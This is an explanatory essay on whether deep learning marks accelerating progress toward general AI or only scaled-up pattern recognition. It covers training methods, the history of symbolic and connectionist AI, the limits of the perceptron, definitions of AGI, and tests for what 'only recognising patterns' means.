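# Is progress toward general AI accelerating, or is it scaled-up pattern recognition? The debate over the significance of deep learning

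## What the dispute is about

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers adjust a large network of simple calculating units until its outputs fit a body of examples, instead of writing rules for the task. Image classifiers, translation software and chatbots such as ChatGPT all use it. Researchers disagree about its significance. Some regard it as the field's one major advance in two decades, a powerful form of pattern recognition that has since grown mainly because computers have become more powerful. Others think AI's general ability is rising fast, and faster each year, toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

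### How the systems work

A neural network is a series of calculations arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers representing the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit there multiplies these numbers by adjustable factors, called *weights*, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sum (a common one replaces any negative result with zero) and passes the result on. The last layer gives the output, such as a probability for each of a thousand labels. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes image models in which early layers respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These features develop during training without anyone programming them.

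Training usually starts from random weights. Suppose the network receives a photograph of a cat and gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.3. A formula, the *loss* $L$, turns the error into a number, which falls as the output approaches the right label. Calculus then supplies, for every weight $w$, the slope $\partial L/\partial w$: how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Each weight takes a small step the other way:

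$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This procedure is called *gradient descent*. An algorithm called *backpropagation* finds all the slopes in one sweep, from the last layer back to the first, which keeps the computation manageable even for networks with billions of weights. After many such steps, the engineers test the network on photographs that were not in the training data. Success on these new photographs is called *generalisation*, and much of the dispute is about how far it extends.

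A language model is trained by the same procedure, with text in place of photographs. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. A model that gave the right token a probability of one quarter every time would have a loss of log 4, which corresponds to a "perplexity" of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this quantity as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Encoding some arithmetic in its weights helps a model compress text, because it makes the next line of a worked sum easier to predict.

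Developers then refine the model, largely through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful outputs. The reward sometimes reflects human preferences, and for mathematics and code it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right or the program runs. This stage matters for the argument about patterns because it makes the model's own successful attempts more likely, whether or not any human text contains them, whereas in pretraining the right answer is whatever a person wrote. Pretraining loss does not measure this second stage, as Kaplan points out, so a chart of falling loss leaves out part of what newer models can do.

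*Reasoning models* are language models that developers have trained, largely in this way, to write out intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and stays dry until drowned. A model without the intermediate steps answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and answered "coffee bean". The intermediate steps require more computing power each time someone uses the model.

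Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations each to train, according to Kaplan. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a public clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum a second without a break, 10<sup>26</sup> sums would take them about 400 million years.

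In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet photo-labelling contest by a wide margin. Within a year or so, most computer-vision research had moved to neural networks. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design whose "attention" mechanism weighs which parts of the input bear on which others. Most leading models still use it. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large enough pretrained transformer could take on many tasks from a few examples in its input, and in November 2022 ChatGPT brought such a model to the general public. OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, in 2024. By late 2026 systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude worked as agents, using software tools over long tasks, and a mathematician working with Claude had proved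 the Riemann hypothesis.

### The two positions

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, took the deflationary position at an event in October 2018, arguing that AI had seen only one breakthrough in its history. According to Quartz's *There's only been one AI breakthrough*, he said the headlines about cancer diagnosis and the game of Go described "mere applications that were run on top of the one breakthrough".

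The view that deep learning is scaled-up pattern recognition has a real argument behind it. Hinton showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train a deep network, but by MIT Technology Review's count it took another 26 years for computers to become powerful enough to exploit the method. It also needed data, which Fei-Fei Li supplied by assembling the ImageNet photographs. So even the breakthrough of 2012 came largely from applying an old method with enough examples and fast enough chips, and on the deflationary reading every later model does the same at greater size. On this view, because the method fits weights to examples, it should work well where examples are plentiful or a machine can check the answer, and poorly elsewhere. It can keep improving for as long as someone pays for more chips, yet come no nearer to the flexible intelligence of a person. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor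 at New York University and a long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote in 2012 that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon", and told VentureBeat ten years later that the moon was no closer.

Marcus has kept to this view through the results of 2026. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but says it needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, a program that checks proofs and a vast library of formal mathematics. Because medicine and business have no such checker, Marcus compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, as brute force applied in a special-purpose way. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims that language models have made no progress on six basic problems, including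 continual learning, generalisation and reliability. That claim is too strong, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, a test that drops a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, and such a score is hard to reconcile with no progress on generalisation. The claim about continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training ends, has held up better.

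The opposing view is that progress toward general AI is accelerating and does not depend on a second breakthrough. Its proponents point out that one model can write code, answer legal questions and work through mathematics, though it was not built specifically for any of these tasks. They argue that reinforcement learning then extends its abilities beyond what human text demonstrates. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which places models on a single scale built from many benchmarks and found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two (Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*). The strongest version of this view adds a feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

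Evidence for that loop exists, though outsiders can inspect only part of it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. According to the philosopher Dan Williams, METR judged that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration (Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Much of what the assessors saw could also be interpreted in several ways.

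Williams's position shows how much scepticism about AI has changed. Williams doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively or remake the economy within a few years, but thinks the best sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. In Williams's view, responsible sceptics no longer dismiss the models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 for systems that string words together by statistical association. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the phrase as a joke in a headline about the Riemann proof, but many readers on social media took it literally (Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

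### Four questions in one

Each position is a bundle of answers to four questions:

1. What do the systems do? Do they only match inputs to regularities in their training data, or does some of their work deserve the name of reasoning?
2. How many major advances have there been in the past two decades?
3. How much of the improvement came from computing power, as against better methods and better data?
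4. Is the pace of improvement rising, or is it merely high?

Experts combine the answers in different ways. In a 2022 interview with VentureBeat, Hinton said of the decade since AlexNet that "it's all on the back of the progress in computer hardware", which is close to the deflationary answer on computing power, but he also predicted that rapid progress would continue to accelerate. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, also thought progress was accelerating "if anything", yet held that current approaches would not reach human-level AI. The linguist Emily Bender accepted that 2012 had brought qualitative breakthroughs in classifying images but called any grander claim hype. The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the steady fall in the computing power needed for a given result largely to many small improvements that add up, with the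 transformer as one of a few exceptions. If this is right, counting breakthroughs is a poor guide to how much the methods have improved.

Progress can accelerate after a single advance. Let $E$ stand for effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency gains from better methods, and suppose it grows by a constant factor $g$ each year, so that $E(t) = E_0\,g^t$. If ability on some scale follows the logarithm of $E$, it rises by the same amount every year, and progress is steady. If ability is proportional to $E$, it grows exponentially, and each year adds more than the last. Neither case requires a new idea. Genewein and colleagues describe both possibilities and conclude that nobody can yet tell which will occur. Progress can also speed up because $g$ itself rises, for example when AI tools make researchers more productive. Conversely, a field could make five real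 breakthroughs in twenty years and still be slowing down.

The questions are related in one respect, because if computing power explained all of the improvement since 2012, no later invention could have mattered much. But an invention may matter because it lets developers use far more computing power, and then any division of the credit between the invention and the computing power is partly arbitrary.

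### Why the definition of AGI matters

Judging progress toward AGI also requires a definition of AGI, and definitions differ enough to reverse the verdict on a single system. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (Bubeck et al.) considered GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to have a form of general intelligence because it could solve novel tasks across mathematics, coding, medicine and law (recounted in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) instead required the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gave equal weight to ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, and measured them by adapting tests designed for people. GPT-4 scored 27%, where 100% would count as AGI.

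Its successor GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. The total more than doubled in about two years, and the score for on-the-spot reasoning, which covers problems that learned habits alone cannot solve, rose from 0 to 7 out of 10. Both models scored 0 for storing new long-term memories. The total therefore shows fast progress, but for anyone who thinks general intelligence requires all the abilities, the memory gap had not begun to close. Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio both signed the paper, so people on different sides of the wider dispute can at least agree on how to measure progress. Not everyone accepts this measure. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reason, that "by reasonable standards" such systems are already generally intelligent.

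The same thing happened with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", having called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's 2018 charter is more exacting, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) points out that Astra's results were uneven against that standard, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-mathematics test and 41.4% on a test closer to real office workflows. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) observes that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

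## Whether pattern recognition used to count as artificial intelligence

People who describe deep learning as mere pattern recognition sometimes also claim that nobody regarded pattern recognition as real AI until neural networks succeeded. If they are right, some of the apparent progress in AI since 2012 comes from applying that name to a less ambitious field.

The claim that pattern recognition did not use to count as artificial intelligence can be about what researchers called AI or about what they thought a thinking machine would need. In the first sense, it is false for the field's first decade and about half true for the next two. The school that dominated the field until the late 1980s fits the claim in the second sense, though even that school gave recognition a large role.

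### The founding decade

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from the plan for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) listed seven aspects of the artificial intelligence problem. One, headed "Neuron Nets", was how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts, and another was how machines could form abstractions from sensory data. Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, had already built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets.

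Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) divided the field into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Minsky argued that a machine cannot solve a hard problem by trying everything (he put the paths through a game of chess at about 10<sup>120</sup>, far too many for any conceivable hardware), so it has to recognise what kind of problem it faces and choose a suitable method. He thought learning needed recognition too, because a machine can apply its record of past situations to a new one only if it can tell what they have in common.

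Minsky's example of a recognition system was Pandemonium, a model by Oliver Selfridge made up of layers of "demons". Each demon in the lowest layer looks for a single feature in the image, such as a vertical line. Above them, a demon for each letter of the alphabet adds up the evidence for its letter, giving some features more weight than others. A demon at the top picks the letter with the highest total. Minsky showed how such a machine could learn its weights from examples. A modern image classifier still ends by computing weighted sums of features and choosing the highest score, but it learns the features as well as the weights.

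Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the best-known learning machine of the period, the *perceptron*. It had 400 light sensors and about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The US Navy paid for it and, in July 1958, before the machine existed, showed the press a simulation of it on an IBM computer. The simulation classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of its field of view, and got 97 right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

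The demonstration had shown little, as the sociologist Mikel Olazaran explains. The perceptron judged images by how far they overlapped on its grid of sensors, so it had not learned what a square is and could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size scattered over the same positions (Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But the publicity does show that pattern recognition counted as artificial intelligence in these years, since people would not have predicted consciousness for a device they placed outside the study of machine intelligence.

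In his 1961 survey, Minsky counted pattern recognition as a main part of AI, but he contrasted work on "nets" with work on "artificial intelligence". Researchers on nets wanted to see how far a machine could get from a small initial endowment, whereas AI researchers used everything they knew to build the most powerful system they could. He expected that nets "will never threaten to compete with their more deliberately designed contemporaries". So he treated recognising patterns as AI, but not doing it with a barely structured neural network. This distinction explains much of the later confusion, because the historical claim conflates the task of recognising patterns with the method used to do it.

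### Two traditions

Minsky's contrast became two traditions, symbolic and connectionist. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and reasons by manipulating them. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a symbolic program called the General Problem Solver. In one example Minsky describes, the program must turn "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S". It compares the two expressions and finds S on the wrong side of "and". It looks up this type of difference in a table, finds the rule that "A and B" equals "B and A", and applies it. Next it finds "implies" where the goal has "or", and rewrites "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q". Finally it swaps P and Q to complete the proof, and anyone can see why it took each step.

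Connectionists build neural networks and let training set the weights, and usually no single weight corresponds to a rule that a person could state.

The symbolic side soon controlled most of the money and prestige. In the standard early collection of AI papers, published in 1963, the editors Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman admitted a bias towards symbolic work and called progress on the neural approach "barely discernible". Olazaran notes that they left out neural-network papers but accepted two on pattern recognition. Minsky had drawn the same distinction. For ten years from 1964, the Pentagon's research agency supplied about three quarters of American AI funding, mostly to a few symbolic centres. Those centres also had the best computers, while a leading neural-network group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had no digital computer for simulations until 1964.

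### What one layer cannot compute

Connectionism had technical troubles as well. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, defined a perceptron as a machine with two stages. A set of detectors $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ examines the image $X$, and each gives a 1 or a 0. The machine multiplies every result by a weight, adds up, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$w_1\varphi_1(X) + w_2\varphi_2(X) + \dots + w_n\varphi_n(X) > \theta$$

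Training changes the weights and the threshold but leaves the detectors alone.

The textbook example of a task beyond such a machine is *exclusive-or*, or XOR. There are two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and the machine should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. If each detector passes on a single input, the weights have to meet four conditions:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Right answer | Condition |
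|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | $0 \le \theta$ |
| 1 | 0 | yes | $w_1 > \theta$ |
| 0 | 1 | yes | $w_2 > \theta$ |
| 1 | 1 | no | $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$ |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$, while adding the two "no" conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 \le 2\theta$. No numbers satisfy both, so training cannot find a solution.

A *hidden layer*, a layer of units between the input and the output, removes the limit. One hidden unit, $h_1$, can switch on when $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$, meaning at least one input is 1, and another, $h_2$, when $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$, meaning both are. The output unit then outputs yes when $h_1 - h_2 > 0.5$. With one input on, only $h_1$ is active and the output is yes. With both on, the hidden units cancel and the output is no. The thresholds in the hidden units are essential. Without them, each hidden unit would pass on a plain weighted sum, and since a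 weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, two layers would do no more than one.

Minsky and Papert used the same arithmetic as in the XOR problem to prove that a perceptron cannot always tell a connected figure from one in separate pieces when each detector covers only a small patch of the image. They drew four long figures that differ only at the ends. The original is in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces again. To classify the figures correctly, the perceptron's total must rise above the threshold when either end changes alone. Since no detector covers both ends, changing both adds the two rises together. The total is then even higher, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

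Wider-ranging detectors help only if they are very large. Minsky and Papert found that to judge connectedness on a grid of 100 by 100 points whose edges wrap around, a perceptron needs detectors that each take in many hundreds of points. Yet some properties that look just as hard are easy to check. Detectors need to look at only three points at a time to check that a figure is convex (has no dents or holes), because any dent or hole leaves a gap between two points of the figure.

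These theorems apply to machines with one trainable layer and restricted detectors. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university course notes, contrasts them with the belief, which many people came to hold, that neural networks in general cannot compute XOR and are useless for vision. Minsky had pointed out in 1961 that an extra layer with one unit for every combination of properties would trivially solve the problem, but $n$ properties would need $2^n$ units, and a hundred properties about 10<sup>30</sup>. In 1969, researchers still lacked an efficient method for training a hidden layer of reasonable size. Backpropagation later provided one, after researchers replaced the all-or-nothing threshold, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, with functions whose slopes can guide the adjustment of the weights.

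XOR is therefore no argument against today's networks, which have many layers. A less famous remark in *Perceptrons* is more relevant to the current debate. Minsky and Papert observed that the machines of the 1960s did well on very simple problems, got worse quickly as the problems became harder, and usually gained little from being made larger. This was a fair judgement of scaling up one design, but it did not hold for later networks with many trained layers, which improved a great deal with size.

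### A separate field

AI and pattern recognition did split. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1982) dated the split to 1955–65 and attributed it partly to a choice between studying problem-solving and studying recognition. He wrote that recognition rejoined AI through robotics in the following decade. Newell, a founder of the symbolic tradition, warned readers that he was a partisan in this history.

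In these years pattern recognition acquired its own journal, *Pattern Recognition*, which began in 1968, and a standard textbook, *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis*, which Richard Duda and Peter Hart published in 1973. The book's statistical methods turn an object into a list of measurements and estimate which class most probably produced them. But pattern recognition and symbolic AI still shared researchers. Duda and Hart both worked at SRI, where the former neural-network group had built Shakey, a robot that planned its movements with symbolic AI. Hart had also helped to invent A*, a classic search method in symbolic AI.

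Olazaran also cites the historian James Fleck's account that the organisers of the main international AI conference of 1973 decided to accept no papers on pattern recognition. The programme partly supports this. dblp's *IJCAI 1973* lists sessions on computer vision and on perception for robots, but none on pattern recognition. Two years earlier, at least three papers had the phrase in their titles, according to the conference index rankdblp. One of them, on an artificial sense of touch, was by Kinoshita, Aida and Mori. In 1973 the same three researchers had a paper on an artificial hand that sorted the objects it grasped, with "pattern classification" in the title (rankdblp), so any ban did not keep out all work of this kind.

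In the 1980s the best-known form of AI was the *expert system*, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) reports that MYCIN, which identified the bacteria behind blood infections and recommended antibiotics, used about 600 rules and matched human experts. It also reports that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by the end of the decade. Ray Solomonoff, who had been at Dartmouth, recalled in a passage quoted in *Funny AI history fact* (2007) that participants at a meeting of the American AI association around 1984 voted that probability was in no way relevant to AI. Such a vote would have excluded most statistical pattern recognition from the field, since it works with probabilities. One man's recollection is weak evidence that the vote took place, but it fits the mood of the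 time. Solomonoff added that a protest group started a workshop on uncertainty the next year.

For roughly two decades from the mid-1960s, researchers who classified images statistically were more likely to call their work pattern recognition than AI. This partly supports the claim that nobody called pattern recognition AI until neural networks succeeded. But the claim is overstated, because recognition was part of AI from the start and remained so in computer vision and robotics.

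### Rules, recognition and skill

The symbolic tradition took an explicit position on what intelligence consists of. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) defined a *physical symbol system* as a machine that holds symbols, combines them into expressions, and creates, changes and destroys those expressions over time. An expression stands for an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Their hypothesis was that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, and by "necessary" that anything with general intelligence, including people, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system.

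Newell and Simon left plenty of room for recognition. They cited research on chess masters, whose skill rests largely on recognising familiar patterns on the board, perhaps 50,000 of them, each linked to suitable moves. They wrote that recognition can take the place of search when a player has enough patterns. But they regarded the patterns as information stored in a symbol system, and would not have accepted recognition as an alternative to their symbolic account of the mind.

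Newell and Simon offered the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false, but today's systems are only an indirect test of it. Even if everyone agreed that some language model had general intelligence, the claim that symbols are necessary would survive if analysis of the network found internal states that work as symbols. A defender could probably find some, because the definition of standing for an object is loose. Symbolic AI's disappointments do not refute the claim that symbols are sufficient either, since Newell and Simon promised only that some organisation of them would work. IEEE Spectrum reports that Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to encode common sense, had 24.5 million rules by 2017 and was nowhere near general intelligence. This counts against the hope that piling up rules would be enough, but other ways of organising symbols might still work.

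From the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that symbolic researchers had misunderstood human skill, because people rely on rules as beginners and stop needing them as they become experts. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed because an instructor said so, while an experienced driver sees the situation as similar to thousands of earlier ones and responds without consulting a rule. Dreyfus also argued on logical grounds that skill cannot rest on rules alone. Someone has to judge whether a rule suits the present circumstances, and if that judgement needs a further rule, the further rule needs another, and so on without end, unless at some point the person simply recognises the situation.

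In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, added up numbers read out about once a second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own. If strong play depended on working through rules step by step, the adding should have badly disrupted his game. But one player's fast games don't show how people think in slow chess, and they reveal even less about how people find proofs, which relies heavily on explicit reasoning. Machines also don't have to play the way people do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions.

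Dreyfus's argument implies that describing deep learning as "pattern recognition" need not be a criticism. If expert skill is mostly recognition, a machine that works by recognition may be closer to human expertise than one that works by rules. But he did not conclude that neural networks would become intelligent. He thought people see the similarities they do because of their bodies, needs and shared way of life, and he doubted that a network without these would generalise as people do.

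The puzzles of the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard show most clearly how demanding recognition can be. He published a hundred of them in a 1967 book that appeared in English as *Pattern Recognition*. Each has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver must say what distinguishes the two sides. In an easy one, the left has triangles and the right has four-sided figures. In another, the left has triangles inside circles and the right has circles inside triangles. Both sides contain the same shapes, so the solver has to notice how the shapes are related. The pictures also vary in irrelevant ways, such as size and position, and the solver must work out which differences to ignore.

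A perceptron only has to weight fixed detectors, but someone solving a Bongard problem has to invent the detector from twelve examples, which is already abstraction. In 1961, Minsky listed the invention of useful new properties as one of the two main problems of pattern recognition. He added that a fixed list of properties can never describe arbitrary relations between the parts of a scene. A system that solved unfamiliar Bongard problems would still be recognising patterns, but it would be wrong to call this "mere" pattern recognition. A high score after training on thousands of similar puzzles would be weaker evidence of abstraction, because the training might have supplied the detectors. François Chollet's ARC puzzles likewise give a few examples and leave the rule unstated.

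### The AI effect and its converse

The meaning of "intelligence" has also changed. In 1961 Minsky suggested that it means little more than the "performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand". On this view, people stop regarding an ability as intelligent once someone explains how a machine does it. Newell observed the same shift among doubters. In the 1940s they denied that machines could have purpose, and in the 1950s that they could have intelligence. By the 1960s they accepted that machines might solve problems but said they could never really learn. People now use the term *AI effect* for this tendency to stop counting whatever machines can do as intelligence.

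The AI effect is a reason to be wary when someone calls an achievement "just pattern recognition" only after a machine has managed it, but the description may still be right. Many people once thought that champion chess would need general intelligence. They were wrong, since Deep Blue played at that level and could do nothing else, and those who then stopped treating chess as a mark of intelligence had learned something. To tell this sort of discovery from prejudice, it helps to check whether the critic gave the reason before the result came in and whether the machine's ability carries over to other tasks. Current language models do better than Deep Blue on the second check, because one model can handle law, code and mathematics.

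Labels can also broaden when a method succeeds. In *The Cycle of AI*, the blogger Justin Skycak gives a mock timeline in which search, expert systems and machine learning each count as AI for about a decade and then become "just" search, expert systems or machine learning. The 2010 entry still counts neural networks as AI. According to Toosi and colleagues, many researchers avoided the term AI after the market for expert systems collapsed, and wrote "informatics" or "analytics" instead. Deep learning later made the term attractive again, and people also began applying it to statistical classifiers of the kind that Duda and Hart had taught as pattern recognition.

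A count of products or papers described as AI would therefore exaggerate progress since 2012, so the suspicion of relabelling is partly justified. But relabelling cannot explain better results on a fixed task, because a program's error rate doesn't depend on what the program is called. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet misclassified 15% of the photographs and the runner-up 26%. By 2017, many entrants misclassified only 5%.

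## What it means to say that a system only recognises patterns

A lower error rate shows that a program has improved, but not how it reaches its answers. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because it was responding to slight movements people made when the taps reached the right number. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell treats such a horse as a cautionary tale for AI and argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

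People who say that AI only recognises patterns suspect it of taking a similar shortcut, but between them they have at least five shortcuts in mind. Each needs its own test, and a system can pass one and fail another.

### Five versions of the charge

A system might simply recall stored cases. To test for this, researchers change the names and numbers in a familiar problem, or set a problem that has no published answer. Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, and test questions often leak into the training data, so a high score on an old public test is weak evidence that a system can do more than recall. But recall cannot explain a proof that nobody had written down before.

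Interpolation is a looser idea, in which the system handles a new case by blending the examples around it. In the strict mathematical sense, a new case is an interpolation only if it is a weighted average of training examples, with no negative weights and a total weight of one. Every feature of the new case must then lie between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the training set. With $N$ random examples, a new value is the lowest or highest of all $N+1$ values with probability $2/(N+1)$. The chance that all of $d$ independent features fall inside the range is therefore

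$$\left(\frac{N-1}{N+1}\right)^{d}$$

In the strict sense, a system interpolates only when a new example lies within the region enclosed by its training examples, which requires every feature to fall within the range seen in training. With a thousand training examples and independent features, the chance of every feature doing so is 99.8% for one feature but about two in a billion for 10,000. The pixels of a real photograph are not independent, but Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun found in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that new images still almost never lie within the enclosed region. Even an ordinary cat classifier therefore extrapolates in the strict sense, so it is false that such systems only interpolate. This does little to answer most critics, who mean that a system fails on kinds of cases left out of its training. A tester can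 check this by holding back a whole kind, for instance by training a network to add numbers of up to three digits and testing it on five-digit numbers.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation, has a more exact complaint. Pearl's remark that deep learning has given us "machines with truly impressive abilities but no intelligence" is the subject of Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and Dana Mackenzie distinguish three levels of causal reasoning: association (what does seeing this tell me?), intervention (what happens if I do this?) and counterfactuals (what would have happened if I had acted differently?). Suppose a hospital has these records for a drug:

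| Illness | Treatment | Patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Drug | 20 | 18 |
| Mild | None | 80 | 64 |
| Severe | Drug | 80 | 40 |
| Severe | None | 20 | 8 |

Of the 100 patients who took the drug, 58 recovered, compared with 72 of the 100 who did not take it. Someone using these records to predict whether a patient will recover should therefore give a lower estimate if the patient took the drug. This inference uses only the association between the drug and recovery, and it is correct as a prediction.

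A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know the effect of an intervention. Half the patients have the mild illness and half the severe one, so if everyone took the drug, ½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70% would recover. If nobody took it, ½ × 80% + ½ × 40% = 60% would. The drug helps, but the people who took it recovered less often because doctors gave it mostly to the severely ill. This calculation assumes that severity is the only thing that affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, and nothing in the table supports that assumption.

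Even a perfect experiment on the drug's effects could not settle whether it would have saved a severely ill patient who went without it and did not recover. If the drug never harms anyone, then 40% of the severely ill recover either way and another 10% recover only with the drug. It would therefore have saved 10 of every 60 patients who fail to recover without it, or one in six. But if the drug cures some patients and harms others, the same averages are compatible with any proportion from one in six to five in six.

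Pearl's levels show that predicting records well does not guarantee good decisions. They apply less clearly to language models, whose training text contains trial results and causal explanations as well as passive observations. A model can repeat that smoking causes cancer without working anything out, so a fair test of causal reasoning has to use an invented system whose causes nobody has described. AI agents that change a program, run it and see what happens are intervening as well as observing.

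The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender and colleagues argue that language models put words together "without any reference to meaning". Bender and Alexander Koller had given the underlying argument a year earlier with a thought experiment. A clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns, from the statistics of the messages alone, to reply as one of the islanders would. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus, which has never encountered a bear or a stick, would have nothing useful to offer.

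This suggests testing whether a system can use words to deal with things it has not read about. Current models often can, and many also process images and operate software, which the octopus could not. But Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. On that definition, useful advice about the bear would not show that the octopus understood it, so performance tests cannot fully settle whether a system only recognises patterns.

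François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, concentrates on how a system acquires its skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Leaving out some weights and averages, the definition amounts to

$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

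Priors are the information about the task that the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training cases do not supply. A program with every answer written in by hand scores zero, however skilful it is, because it has nothing left to generalise. If two programs with the same priors reach the same standard at a game, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent. A test of intelligence in this sense gives a system an unfamiliar task and limited practice.

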